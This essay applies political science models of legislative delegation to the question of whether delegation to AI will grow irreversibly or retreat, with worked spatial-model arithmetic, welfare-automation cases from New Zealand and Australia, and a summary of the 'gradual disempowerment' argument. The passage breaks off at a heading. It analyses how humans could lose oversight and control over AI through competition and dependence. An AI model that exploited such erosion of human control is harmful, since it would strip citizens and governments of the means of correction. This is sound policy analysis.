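# Does political delegation theory predict that delegation to AI will ratchet up or retreat?

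## What delegation is, and what would count as a ratchet or a retreat

Delegation means letting someone else make a decision on one's behalf. Political scientists have studied it mainly inside government, where legislatures pass broad laws and leave agencies to fill in the details. They have built models of when legislatures delegate more or less, and one standard result is that legislatures delegate less to agencies whose aims differ from their own. Governments and companies now delegate to artificial intelligence (AI) too, and some writers on AI risk expect a very different pattern there, in which each handover makes the next more likely and harder to undo. Few published works connect the two literatures, so applying findings about legislatures and agencies to AI is an inference.

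A welfare ministry might let an AI system decide benefit claims, then discover that the system refuses people the ministry meant to pay. The ministry might respond by delegating less, just as a manager usually gives fewer cases to a clerk who gets them wrong. But it might delegate more if it has already let its claims staff go and the cheapest remedy is a newer system with wider powers.

New Zealand has taken a mild version of the first step. The Ministry of Social Development (2025) wrote in response to an information request that it did not use AI to decide benefits and that an employee always made the decision to grant one, although simple rules-based software re-granted some benefits automatically. Within a year, Parliament passed a law under urgency that lets the ministry approve an automated system "to make any decision, exercise any power" under specified provisions, according to 1News'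 *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). The ministry describes a narrower change. Its service arm, Work and Income, told clients in *Modernising our processes* (2026) that the software would make only decisions that follow clear, set criteria, that it would not use generative AI (the kind of model behind ChatGPT), and that a person would review contested decisions.

### The basic terms

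The principal hands over a decision, and the agent makes it on the principal's behalf. In the opening case, the ministry is the principal and the AI system is the agent.

Discretion is the range of choices an agent may make without the principal's further consent. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) treat it as a matter of degree in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*. A law that lets an agency set farm price supports between sixty and ninety percent of a reference price gives the agency some discretion, while a law that fixed the permitted level of benzene in workplace air at one part per million would give it almost none.

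They also measured discretion. For each law, they took the share of major provisions that gave the executive branch a decision to make, then subtracted an allowance for constraints such as time limits, spending caps, appeals procedures and reporting duties. If 40 percent of a law's provisions delegate and the law contains seven of the fourteen kinds of constraint on their list, the allowance is half of 40 percent, and the law scores 20 percent. Across 257 major American laws from 1947 to 1992, the average share of delegating provisions was 28 percent and average discretion was 18 percent. The index is a little broader than the definition above because it counts reporting duties as constraints, even though an agency that only has to file a report afterwards doesn't need anyone's consent.

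The political scientists McCubbins, Noll and Weingast earlier defined discretion as everything an agency could do that lawmakers would be unable to agree to overturn. This is the room for bureaucratic drift, in which an agency moves policy away from what the lawmakers intended. Epstein and O'Halloran prefer to define discretion by its legal limits, which can be tighter because courts can strike down a decision that a divided legislature would have let stand. The same gap probably exists with AI, though this is an inference. What a ministry has authorised a system to do may differ a good deal from what the ministry would in practice fail to notice or correct.

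Divergence, written as *b* in the formal models, is the distance between the outcome the agent wants and the outcome the principal wants. The idea can apply to an AI system even if the system doesn't want anything. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, keep principal-agent theory's assumption of divergence but alter it for AI, where a system's outputs can depart from the principal's goals because of biased training data, errors in the model's specification or badly defined objectives. For AI, *b* is best read as the distance between the outcomes a system tends to produce and the outcomes its principal wants.

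Divergence can also grow when the principal changes and the agent does not. In 2022 Australia changed the law on cutting off job seekers' payments to give human decision-makers more discretion over whether to do so. Nobody coded the extra step into the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically for over two years, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. *The Legislative Politics of Legislative Delegation* (Postell, 2019) distinguishes bureaucratic drift from a related problem in legislatures, coalitional drift, in which later majorities steer policy away from the bargain that an earlier majority struck.

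Oversight is whatever the principal does to learn how the agent decides and to correct it. It can come before the agent decides, as when a legislature prescribes an agency's procedures, or afterwards, through hearings and budgets. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), Amanda Renteria, chief executive of the non-profit Code for America, recommends both kinds for AI in American welfare programmes. She suggests trying a system in a few small counties before a whole state adopts it, and watching for sharp drops in eligibility, which could be a sign that the system needs correcting. Close oversight is compatible with wide discretion, since a ministry may study every decision a system makes and still let all of them take effect.

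### The chain from voters to software

The ministry in the opening case is the system's principal, but it is also the legislature's agent. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, a comparison of 17 West European countries since 1945, follows delegation through four stages: from voters to their representatives, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants. An AI system that decides claims adds a fifth stage.

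The New Zealand law shows that who delegates depends on the stage. Parliament's part ended with the Act, which received assent on 4 June 2026, as New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) records. The ministry then approved particular systems. One official notice, Ministry of Social Development's *Use of an automated electronic system* (2026), covers the review of two benefits for children whose parents are not supporting them, which the ministry must carry out at least once every 52 weeks. Parliament gave the ministry considerable discretion, because the ministry chooses which decisions to automate within the listed provisions. By its own account, the ministry gave the software very little, because set criteria fix the result. Any answer to whether New Zealand delegated more in 2026 therefore has to specify whether it means delegation from Parliament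 to the ministry or from the ministry to the software.

When a government buys its AI system, the supplier is also part of the chain of delegation. The supplier is the ministry's agent under a contract, but it also builds and updates the system, so its choices may cause the system to diverge from what the ministry wants. Oversight is harder at this link. Axios reports that AI developers do not have to explain how their products work, and that many people defend this by saying the information is proprietary. Classical models assume that a single, united principal writes the contract and that the agent can only accept or reject it. Wuttke and colleagues doubt that governments keep this bargaining power when they depend on outside vendors and standardised tools.

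Principals at different links in the chain of delegation can want different things. A minister may want to drop a system that the ministry's managers find indispensable, and a legislature can restrict what either of them does. A claim that "the principal retreats" therefore needs to specify which principal.

### Narrowing, replacing and taking back

A principal that is unhappy with an agent can respond in three ways, which people often confuse. It can narrow the agent's discretion, as when the ministry keeps the system but lets it only approve claims, and sends every refusal to a case worker. It can replace the agent, as when the ministry cancels one supplier's system and installs another's. Or it can take the task back, so that case workers decide the claims again.

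Narrowing and taking back are both retreats because they leave the AI deciding less than before, but replacement is not a retreat. Suppose the old system decided 10,000 claims a month without anyone's approval and the new one decides the same 10,000. The ministry has punished a supplier and may have reduced divergence, but people decide no more claims than they did before. Delegation can even grow when a system is replaced, if officials trust the new one enough to give it harder cases. Someone who counted cancelled contracts as retreats could therefore report many retreats in a country where delegation to AI was rising.

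For a minister, first adopting an AI system replaces one agent with another, because software now decides claims that the minister had already delegated to civil servants. Because the question here is about delegation to AI, the relevant distinction is whether a person or a machine decides. A claim that moves from software to a case worker therefore counts as a task taken back, even though the minister has only exchanged one agent for another.

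Some real cases are hard to classify. Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist* reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had rolled back the automatic suspension of universal credit, a welfare payment. This is a retreat, but the kind depends on what staff now do. If the software still flags claims and staff decide whether to suspend them, the department has narrowed the system's discretion. If staff now find the doubtful claims as well, the department has taken the task back.

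### Comparing conditions and following a path

A comparative static compares how much a principal delegates under two different conditions, everything else being equal. One example is the result that legislatures delegate less to agencies whose aims differ from their own. Stated positively, this is the ally principle: a principal gives more discretion to an agent whose aims are closer to its own. A path, by contrast, is the actual course of delegation over the years, during which other conditions change too.

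The two can point in opposite directions. Besides divergence, the models contain uncertainty, *R*, which is how far outcomes can vary for reasons the agent can see and the principal cannot. By the uncertainty principle, a principal gives more discretion when it knows less about the matter than the agent does. If *D* is the amount delegated, then for small changes, roughly,

change in *D* = (effect of *b* on *D* × change in *b*) + (effect of *R* on *D* × change in *R*).

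Delegation decreases as *b* rises and increases as *R* rises. If cases became obscure to a ministry's own staff quickly enough, the ministry could distrust its AI system more each year and still delegate more to it each year, which would be consistent with the ally principle.

The formula also treats the principal as choosing afresh each time, regardless of what it delegated before. A ratchet is a process in which delegation grows easily and is hard to reverse, so its level rises over time. This requires past delegation to affect the present choice, so a rise in delegation is not enough to establish a ratchet. Suppose a ministry lets a system decide 30 percent of claims, raises the share to 70 percent when the error rate falls, and then sees errors climb back to where they began. If the share returns to 30 percent, the ministry was responding to conditions in both directions. If the share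 falls only to 65 percent, there is a ratchet. One retreat does not refute a ratchet, since delegation that is hard to reverse can still sometimes be reversed.

Epstein and O'Halloran's study reports both a comparative static and a path. In the comparative static, laws passed under divided government, when different parties held the presidency and at least one chamber of Congress, gave the executive about four percentage points less discretion than laws passed under unified government, and average discretion was 18 percent. In the path, the yearly average was high in the 1960s and low in the 1980s, with a downward trend overall. Delegation stayed roughly level while Congress attached more constraints to it. Epstein and O'Halloran remark that scholars' worries changed along with the yearly average. In the late 1960s it was natural to fear that delegation would keep expanding, and by the late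 1980s writers spoke of carefully limited grants of authority.

Their curve counts each law only in the year Congress passed it, so it shows new grants of authority rather than the total in force. About half the laws in the sample put an expiry date on some of the authority they granted, but grants without one stay in force until someone repeals or amends them. The total could therefore have kept rising while each year's additions shrank, if new grants outweighed those that lapsed or were repealed. The comparison between divided and unified government also covers only what Congress gives at the outset. It doesn't show that an agent who already holds discretion will lose it after turning out to diverge from its principal, and extending that claim to AI takes a further inference. The ministry in the opening case faces this question of withdrawing discretion, because it has discovered wrongful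 refusals by a system it already uses.

### Three positions

On the retreat view, a principal that finds its agent departing from its wishes gives the agent less discretion, and delegation rises or falls as its benefits and drawbacks change. Epstein and O'Halloran call delegation by Congress "a self-regulating system". Applying this view to AI is an inference from work like theirs.

On the ratchet view, competition pushes firms and governments to cede decisions to AI because those that hold back fall behind. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose influence over economies, states and cultures step by step in this way, and that the loss could be effectively irreversible.

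On the instability view, a principal wants an agent who is both capable and controllable but cannot fully have both, so the principal faces pressure to delegate more for competence and less for control. Wuttke and colleagues take this dilemma from Kenneth Abbott and co-authors and apply it to governments' use of AI, where early success may lead governments to use a system more widely before the loss of control becomes apparent.

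## The case for retreat: distrusted agents are given less discretion

The case for retreat starts from Epstein and O'Halloran's argument that Congress, in making policy, faces the same choice as a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it from a supplier. Congress can write the details of a law in its own committees, or it can pass a general law and let an agency fill them in. Committee members have less time and expertise than agency staff, and they tend to trade votes for each other's local projects (logrolling). An agency, however, may pursue aims that legislators don't share. On this account, Congress delegates until the disadvantages of delegating a little more would equal the benefits.

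Epstein and O'Halloran assume that legislators want above all to be re-elected, so legislators judge delegation by its political consequences. Airline safety is a good candidate for delegation because it needs technical knowledge, voters give legislators no credit for safe flights, and everyone in government wants fewer crashes. Legislators have more reason to write tax law themselves, because they gain a great deal from giving well-organised groups special breaks. One summary of the Tax Reform Act of 1969 listed 136 major provisions, only three of which delegated substantive authority to the executive.

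Epstein and O'Halloran describe delegation as a self-regulating system and predicted that it would rise and fall. When voters' demands or control of the branches change, the relative drawbacks of legislating and delegating change too, and legislators shift work to or from the agencies. Epstein and O'Halloran were answering critics who wanted American courts to enforce the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving away its power to legislate. Those critics feared that Congress would hand over more and more authority and take little interest in how agencies used it. Some writers now have a similar fear about AI.

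*Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) describes one such rise and fall, over the closing of American military bases. After the Vietnam War the government closed nearly five hundred bases, and many members of Congress suspected that it had chosen them to hurt Democrats. In 1976 Congress required a full environmental study before any closure, and closures stopped for twelve years. By 1988 the cold war was easing and money was short, so closing bases became attractive again. But the Democrats who controlled Congress still didn't trust a Republican Defense Department to choose which bases to close.

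In 1988 Congress let an independent commission choose which bases to close. At most half of the commission's staff could be people who had worked for the Defense Department, and every closure had to pay for itself within six years. The secretary of defense and Congress could accept or reject the commission's list but could not amend it. The commission recommended closing 86 bases, and Congress used almost the same procedure in 1991, 1993 and 1995. The 1976 law was a retreat because it limited the department's freedom to close bases. The 1988 law increased delegation again, but to a different agent and under tight limits.

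### The model

Political scientists usually express this reasoning as a spatial model, in which policies and outcomes are points on a line. *Delegation* (2013), a chapter in the textbook *Formal Models of Domestic Politics*, starts with a simple model of a legislature and an agency, then adds limits on the agency's discretion. A very simple version is enough to derive both the ally principle and the uncertainty principle.

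Suppose a legislature wants steady farm incomes, and an agency can raise or lower price supports after the harvest. The outcome is the agency's policy *p* plus a shock *s*, which is equally likely to take any value between −*R* and *R*. Only the agency sees the shock before it acts. The legislature wants an outcome of 0, while the agency favors farmers more and wants an outcome of *b*. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and what it wants, so a miss twice as large is four times as bad. The legislature sets a limit *d*, which courts enforce, and the agency may choose any policy from −*d* to *d*.

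With no discretion, policy stays at 0 and the outcome equals the shock. The legislature's average loss is then *R*²/3, which is 33.3 when *R* is 10. With unlimited discretion, the agency cancels every shock and the outcome is always *b*, so the legislature loses *b*². That loss is only 4 when *b* is 2, but it is 36 when *b* is 6, slightly more than the loss with no delegation.

A limit gives the legislature something between the two. The agency would like to set *p* = *b* − *s*. If the limit allows this, the outcome is *b*. If the shock is so low that the agency would need a policy above *d*, the agency stops at *d* and the outcome is *s* + *d*. If the shock is so high that it would need a policy below −*d*, it stops at −*d* and the outcome is *s* − *d*. Averaging the squared outcome over all possible shocks gives, for limits up to *R* − *b*,

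loss = [(*R* − *d*)³/3 + *d* × *b*²] / *R*.

The slope of this loss as *d* increases is [*b*² − (*R* − *d*)²] / *R*. It is negative as long as *R* − *d* is greater than *b*, so the legislature gains by widening the limit until

*d* = *R* − *b*.

Beyond that point the lower limit never stops the agency, and the loss becomes [(*b*³ + (*R* − *d*)³)/3 + *b*² × (*R* − *b* + *d*)] / 2*R*. The loss rises with *d* until it reaches *b*², when the agency has all the discretion it can use. So the best limit is *R* − *b*, or zero if *b* is *R* or more.

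With *R* = 10 and *b* = 2, the best limit for the legislature is 8. In four cases out of five, the agency can deliver its preferred outcome of 2, which gives the legislature a loss of 4. In the remaining fifth, the shock is so low that the agency runs into the limit, and the outcome falls between −2 and 2. Those outcomes average 0, which is what the legislature wants, and a looser limit would move that average towards the agency's preferred outcome. The legislature's average loss across all cases is 3.5.

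| Divergence *b* | Best limit *d* | Loss at the best limit | Loss with unlimited discretion | Loss with no delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.5 | 4 | 33.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 21.6 | 36 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 33.3 | 100 | 33.3 |

The ally principle appears in this table as the decline in *d*, with the agency losing one unit of discretion for each unit of divergence. The uncertainty principle follows from the same formula, because the agency gains one unit of discretion for each unit added to *R*.

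The model also implies that a legislature will narrow a distrusted agency's discretion long before it stops delegating to it. An agency with *b* = 6 keeps half the discretion of an agency with *b* = 2, because even a rather unfaithful expert can cancel some of the worst shocks. In the model, a legislature that chooses *d* well never loses more than 33.3, which is what it would lose by setting *d* to zero and doing without the agency.

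*Politics, Delegation, and Bureaucracy* (Huber and Shipan, 2009) reviews some models in which the usual arguments about delegation do not hold. Exceptions to the ally principle matter later, when capable agents are also distrusted.

### What Congress did with agents it distrusted

Epstein and O'Halloran tested their theory on the 257 laws described above, using their index of discretion. They built the sample from political scientist David Mayhew's list of important postwar legislation and took each law's provisions from the summaries in *Congressional Quarterly*.

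Some of the constraints that the index counts were much more common than others. Nearly four in five laws required agencies to follow particular procedures when making rules, and about half imposed reporting duties, spending caps or expiry dates. Only 7 percent named an outside body to review the agency's work. Twenty-five laws gave the executive no discretion at all, many of them on tax, social security or the minimum wage. Only nine scored above 50 percent on the index. The laws that gave the most discretion mostly concerned defence, health or the environment.

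They then estimated how discretion varied with three factors: conflict between Congress and the president, conflict between a committee and the rest of its chamber, and the complexity of the subject. The drop of four percentage points under divided government is a little over a fifth of the 18 percent average. On a finer measure of partisan conflict, discretion also fell, by a little under two points for each ten points by which the president's opponents led in seats. Laws from committees that held more hearings, a rough sign of complex subjects, gave the executive more discretion. All these estimates were statistically significant, and the three factors had about equally strong effects.

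Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress gave more authority to the executive when a committee's views were far from those of its party as a whole. (One line in their article predicts the opposite, but the argument and the results both point to more delegation.) They explain that members who don't trust their own specialists on the committee would rather risk delegating to an agency. A principal therefore compares its agent with the alternative, and an agent can gain discretion without becoming any more faithful if the alternative gets worse.

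A rival explanation of delegation is that legislators want to avoid blame. Under this explanation, which Postell calls the abdication hypothesis, members care so much more about re-election than about policy that they willingly let agencies make unpopular decisions. If so, an agency's divergence from their policy preferences would do little to deter them from delegating. Postell objects that members of Congress work hard to influence what agencies do, which would be strange if they didn't care about the results. Epstein and O'Halloran add that Congress writes its own laws on tax and social security, even though these are difficult subjects. But their account of airline safety also relies on legislators avoiding a subject that can only bring them blame, so the two explanations overlap more than the debate suggests.

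There are reasons to be cautious about the four-point effect. Some presidents don't fit it. Congress gave little discretion throughout Jimmy Carter's presidency, although his own party controlled both chambers, and unusually much to Richard Nixon in his first two years, when the other party controlled Congress. More generally, the article's regressions have no term for the year. Government was divided for 8 of the 22 years from 1947 to 1968, then for 20 of the 24 years from 1969 to 1992. Discretion was falling over the same period. Some of the effect that the regressions attribute to divided government could therefore be due to other changes in those years, such as the growth of Congress's staff or the spread of new administrative procedures.

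The fall in discretion is also slightly awkward evidence for retreat, since it came mainly from extra constraints. Epstein and O'Halloran suggest that as government grew more complex, a fixed number of legislators needed courts, interest groups and other officials to help them keep watch. Since the index counts reporting duties as constraints, part of the decline may have come from Congress watching its agents more closely while letting them decide just as much.

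### Detailed laws as a sign of distrust

Huber and Shipan (2002), in *Deliberate Discretion?*, extended the argument beyond Congress to labour laws in different countries and health laws in the American states. They studied how much detail legislators put into a law. A vague law leaves much of the policy to officials, and adding detail makes it harder for them to adopt policies that the legislature dislikes. Huber and Shipan argued that politicians have more incentive to control policy through detailed instructions when their aims are further from those of bureaucrats.

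Laws on the same subject can differ greatly in how specific they are. Texas wrote a long, specific law about its managed health-care system, while a law on the same subject elsewhere was less detailed. Ireland passed a precise law against sexual harassment, while Germany's was far more open to interpretation. Huber and Shipan conclude in *Deliberate Discretion?* that such differences are "systematic and even predictable".

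Huber and Shipan use four factors to explain why some laws are more detailed than others. The chapter *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems* lists conflict between the legislature and the agency, and conflict between the legislature's two chambers. Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan*, a set of old notes by graduate students, lists the other two, which are the legislature's capacity to write detailed laws and whether it has other ways of controlling an agency. Legislators who can rely on courts or later vetoes have less need to spell everything out in advance.

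Detail is an imperfect sign of distrust, however, because drafting habits differ between countries. German drafters may write less detailed laws because their legal tradition favours general principles, whatever the legislature thinks of the officials. Comparing American states avoids some of this problem. Huber and Shipan measured detail by length, which has its own problems. In *Using Deep and Active Learning Classifiers to Identify Congressional Delegation*, Bussing, Lerner and Spell (2022) compared length with a classifier they had trained to recognise delegation in bills. They found that longer bills devoted a smaller share of their sections to delegation, as expected if length meant tighter control, but the relationship was extremely weak. They suspect that much of the text in long bills has nothing to do with delegation, and so does little to constrain anyone.

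### Two kinds of costly oversight

Whether the burden of oversight leads a legislature to delegate less or more depends on which part of oversight takes money and time. The legislature should delegate less if watching an agency is expensive, since it must supervise any authority it hands over, but more if writing precise instructions is expensive, since it must draft every restriction it imposes.

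In the spatial model, delegation can fall when supervision takes effort and rise when drafting limits takes effort. With *R* = 10 and *b* = 6, the best limit on discretion is 4. If supervising each unit of discretion takes the legislature one unit of effort, measured on the same scale as its losses, the best limit falls to about 3.2. If supervision takes no effort but narrowing the agency's discretion takes one unit of drafting effort per unit, the best limit rises to 6.

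Drafting laws is much harder for some legislatures than for others. Boushey and McGrath (2016) contrast the professional legislatures of the federal government and California with the citizen legislatures that work beside fully professional executives in most American states. A professional legislature can choose what to delegate and keep control of policy. A citizen legislature has less choice, because its members may distrust an agency just as much but lack the time or knowledge to write the law that would restrain it.

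Detailed instructions may not help a legislature much, even when it is able to write them. Epstein and O'Halloran quote the political scientist Terry Moe's observation that politicians who specify everything an agency must do also damage its ability to do the job. The model only partly captures this loss, because its limit stops the agency from responding to large shocks but leaves it just as competent at everything else. Vakilifathi (2018), in *What is the Effect of Statutory Discretion on Agency Loss?*, pointed out that leading works had assumed that tighter laws reduce the harm from unfaithful agencies, but that nobody had yet tested this against evidence. The retreat view depends on the same assumption. A principal has much less reason to narrow an agent's discretion if doing so makes the agent less useful but no more faithful within the new limits.

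The distinction matters for AI, although applying it there is an inference. An office would complain that its software is hard to control whether the software is hard to audit or rules for every case are hard to write down. The first problem gives the office a reason to leave fewer decisions to the software, while the second gives it a reason to leave more and may be why it bought the software.

### Reading thousands of laws by machine

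Much of the evidence so far comes from laws that people read and coded by hand, which limits how many they can cover. Since about 2020, political scientists have trained software to do this work. Anastasopoulos and Bertelli (2020) used machine learning to estimate delegation and constraint in all European Union directives and regulations from 1958 to 2017, and reproduced the measures from an earlier hand-coded study. In *Delegation Across Democracies*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2025) trained language models that already specialised in legal text to identify provisions that delegate. When tested on landmark American laws, the models identified these provisions with high accuracy, even on modest computers. This method can measure delegation in different legal systems, but does not by itself test why legislatures delegate.

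Napolio (2025), in *Measuring Executive Agency Ideology Using Large Language Models*, came closer to a test by having ChatGPT place American agencies on a scale from liberal to conservative for the years 1949 to 2020. The scores predicted how much Congress delegated to agencies between 1949 and 2018, in line with the ally principle. This extends the evidence well past 1992. Napolio found that the scores correlated strongly with existing measures but did not simply copy them, which eases the concern that ChatGPT was repeating what political scientists had already written about these agencies.

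Bussing and colleagues studied a much shorter period in more detail. They looked at bills from 2007 to 2010, when Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress and the presidency passed from George W. Bush to Barack Obama. In the 488 laws they analysed, delegation did not jump when Obama took office, which suggests that Congress was not judging agencies by who was president. Delegation increased slightly in bills that passed the Senate, though the increase was only weakly significant, and it did not increase in bills that passed the House. Congress instead delegated less in bills that relied on agencies that were more conservative or more independent of politicians.

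These results support the ally principle but change what counts as an ally. Epstein and O'Halloran treated the executive as a team under the president, so they could use divided government as a measure of distrust. Bussing and colleagues argue that Congress sees separate agencies, each with its own lasting character. Their test of divided government is weak because it rests on a single change of president, while Epstein and O'Halloran covered 46 years. Their finding about agencies is harder to dismiss because it rests on thousands of bills. But they measured only the share of sections that delegate, and left out the constraints that account for much of the change Epstein and O'Halloran found.

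Evidence from US states fits both views. *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* (Vannoni, Ash and Morelli 2021) used software that parses the grammar of laws to find who may do what. When reforms made state agencies more independent, legislatures wrote more detailed laws for them. Legislatures also delegated more to governors under unified government. The first result is especially relevant to the retreat view because legislatures gave agencies less discretion after the agencies themselves became harder to control.

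Distrust can also change who receives authority without changing how much legislators delegate. *All Their Eggs in One Basket?* (2018) cites research showing that Congress spreads authority over more agencies when government is divided. Its own analysis of significant laws from 1947 to 2012 finds that Congress used fewer agencies when the House and Senate were closer in ideology. The Revenue Act of 1948 relied on the Treasury alone despite divided government, and the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005 relied on thirteen agencies despite unified government. Someone looking at only one of those thirteen agencies might mistake its narrow grant of power for a retreat.

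### What the theory implies for AI

If the theory carries over to AI, which is an inference, a ministry that found its system's divergence had risen from 2 to 6 would cut the system's discretion from 8 to 4. It would probably keep the system for simpler claims, since it would still be better off with a limited system than with none. If the supplier then repaired the fault, the ministry would widen the limit again. A given divergence would lead to the same discretion whether delegation was rising or falling, and the ministry would never do worse than if its own staff had decided everything.

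Sandri and Novelli find in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* that researchers largely agree that AI amplifies existing democratic problems rather than creating entirely new ones, which gives some reason to think that older theories may apply. But this conclusion is about democracy in general, and a problem can grow so large that the conditions under which legislatures managed it no longer hold.

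The retreat view implies that when a ministry comes to distrust an AI system, and nothing else changes, the system loses some of its powers. This assumes that there is one principal, that it knows *b*, that *R* stays fixed, and that the principal can choose *d* freely each time. Delegation to AI could still be high under this view, since a system with no divergence would get as much discretion as it could use. Delegation could also keep rising for decades without any ratchet if AI systems became more faithful each year, or if officials found more of their work hard to follow.

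When a system has more than one principal, its preferences can match one principal's and diverge from another's. Suppose that a finance minister wants an outcome of 6, because strict decisions save money, while the welfare minister wants 0. A system with *b* = 6 has a divergence of zero for the finance minister, who would give it unlimited discretion, and a divergence of 6 for the welfare minister, who would give it less. Whether the government retreats then depends on which minister decides, and the model does not cover how that is settled.

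A ministry that doesn't know *b* may not realise it has reason to retreat. If it believes *b* is 2, it sets the limit at 8 and expects a loss of 3.5. If *b* is really 6, its loss is 25.3. Legislators often learn about an agency's faults from the companies and groups it regulates, which tend to be organised and quick to complain. Benefit claimants are usually less organised, so a ministry may take longer to learn of a problem.

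The assumption that *R* is fixed matters because delegation may change what the principal knows. Suppose claims staff leave after the ministry installs its system, and those who remain understand fewer of the cases, so *R* rises from 10 to 14. If *b* rises from 2 to 6 over the same years, the best limit is still 8. The ministry then has no reason to reduce the system's discretion, even though it has much more reason to distrust the system. The loss from doing without the system would now be 65.3, about twice as much as before.

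The case for retreat depends more than it seems to on the last assumption, that the principal can change *d* freely. In the example with *R* = 10, where *b* has risen from 2 to 6 and the limit is still 8, the divergence has raised the ministry's loss by almost 22 units, to 25.3. Cutting the limit to 4 would reduce the loss by only 3.7, to 21.6, because most of the damage comes from having a less faithful agent at all. If rewriting the rules, retraining staff and settling with the supplier cost more than 3.7, the ministry does better to leave the system's powers alone.

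## The case for a ratchet: competition and dependence

The spatial model has a single principal. When that principal narrows the discretion of an agent it distrusts, it loses some of the agent's expertise, but no competitor profits from its caution. The case for a ratchet starts from the fact that most firms and governments that use AI do have competitors. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of human influence they fear could happen if managers, ministers and consumers just kept following ordinary incentives, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

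### Why firms and states would hand over decisions

A human expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night. Employers must also pay minimum wages, meet safety standards and contribute to social security for their workers, but few comparable rules applied to AI systems when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025. They also expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions about investments and suppliers. A firm that had a person check each of those decisions would then fall behind firms that did not, and might go out of business, so even managers who dislike giving up control may do it.

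States face similar pressure from other states, especially in defence and economic planning, and they also want cheaper and more consistent administration. Governments may find AI easier to control than officials, who can take bribes, build their own power or refuse an order. One inference from the spatial model is that a minister who believes software has a lower *b* than civil servants will delegate more to it, so the ally principle can itself increase delegation to AI. But a refusal that looks like divergence to a minister may protect citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that police and soldiers sometimes refuse orders, and that automating their work would weaken this check.

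People also prepare for automation before it arrives. If an insurer expects AI to take over underwriting in five years, it has little reason to train underwriters now, and students have little reason to enter the field. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. The expectation partly fulfils itself, because fewer skilled underwriters are available when the insurer decides whether to use AI.

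Laws could require human oversight of important decisions or limit what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues favour such measures but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, because firms have a strong reason to get around rules that cost them a great deal. A country that adopted strict limits on its own might keep its citizens in charge but end up poorer and weaker than countries without them. Kulveit and colleagues quote an earlier study of rivalry between states, which concluded that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

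### Losing influence without delegating it

Kulveit and colleagues make a claim about influence, of which delegated decisions are only one part. A factory worker influences her employer partly because she can strike. If the factory can run without her, she loses that leverage, even though she never delegated a decision to anyone. Citizens could lose influence over their governments in a similar way. Most states depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives rulers a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. As co-author David Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar of states that live on taxes from AI profits.

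Delegation to AI could therefore level off while people's influence kept falling. A count of the decisions AI systems make would not show that decline.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and public opinion may not correct each other, because a healthy institution can weaken itself by making up for the faults of another. If automation took away most people's wages, for example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for money, and the government would no longer need their taxes. Companies could meanwhile spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco firms did for decades.

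Delegation to AI can retreat only if someone in the chain from voters to software both wants to narrow the AI system's discretion and has the power to do so. If voters lose control over ministers, the ministers' own distrust of AI may be the only restraint left, and competition with rival states may discourage them from acting on it.

### Rivalry between principals

Delegation models such as Epstein and O'Halloran's leave out this rivalry, because no other legislature takes Congress's place if it chooses badly. The example below, which uses invented numbers, extends the spatial model slightly to show how much a rival can matter.

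Suppose two insurers use AI systems to set premiums. For each, *R* is 10 and *b* is 6, so an insurer with no rival would set the limit on discretion at 4 and lose 21.6. Now suppose that systems with more discretion win customers. Each insurer gains one unit for each unit of discretion its system has beyond its rival's, and loses one for each unit it falls short. Only discretion that a system can use counts, and with these numbers neither system would ever choose a policy above 16.

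Once *d* is above 4, widening the limit increases an insurer's loss at a rate of [*b*² − (*R* − *d*)²] / 2*R*, which here is [36 − (10 − *d*)²] / 20. The insurer goes on widening it until this rate reaches the one unit that it gains on its rival. That happens when (10 − *d*)² is 16, so

*d* = 6.

The other insurer makes the same calculation. Since both choose 6, neither has an edge, and each loses 22.7 instead of 21.6. The table shows insurer A's loss, including what it gains or loses from the rivalry.

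| Insurer A's limit | Loss if B's limit is 4 | Loss if B's limit is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.6 | 23.6 |
| 6 | 20.7 | 22.7 |

Insurer A does better at 6 than at 4 whatever insurer B does, yet both would do better if both stayed at 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each insurer delegates too much even though it knows exactly how far its system diverges from what the insurer wants, so knowing the danger is not enough to stop a principal from delegating too much.

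Delegation in the example stops growing at 6, but stronger rivalry would take it further. If each unit of advantage were worth slightly more than 1.35 instead of 1, both insurers would drop their limits altogether and each would lose 36, more than the 33.3 each would lose by delegating nothing. The single principal could always avoid doing worse than with no delegation by choosing *d* well. Even with the stronger rivalry, delegation would stop growing once the systems had all the discretion they could use.

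The ally principle still holds under rivalry, too. If *b* were 2, the two insurers would give their systems unlimited discretion, and if *b* then rose to 6, they would both cut that discretion to 6. If the rivalry ended, they would both go back to 4. So rivalry by itself increases delegation but does not make it hard to reverse.

Dependence could do that. Suppose both insurers stop training underwriters while they compete, and *R* rises from 10 to 14, as it did for the ministry that lost its claims staff. The same rivalry is now just strong enough to make unlimited discretion the best choice. If the rivalry later ended, each insurer would cut the limit only to 8, twice the level it started from, and would keep it there until it rebuilt its staff. This is a limited ratchet, because it depends on skills fading that far and recovering slowly, both of which are assumptions that the arithmetic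 cannot establish.

### Would owners and leaders allow it?

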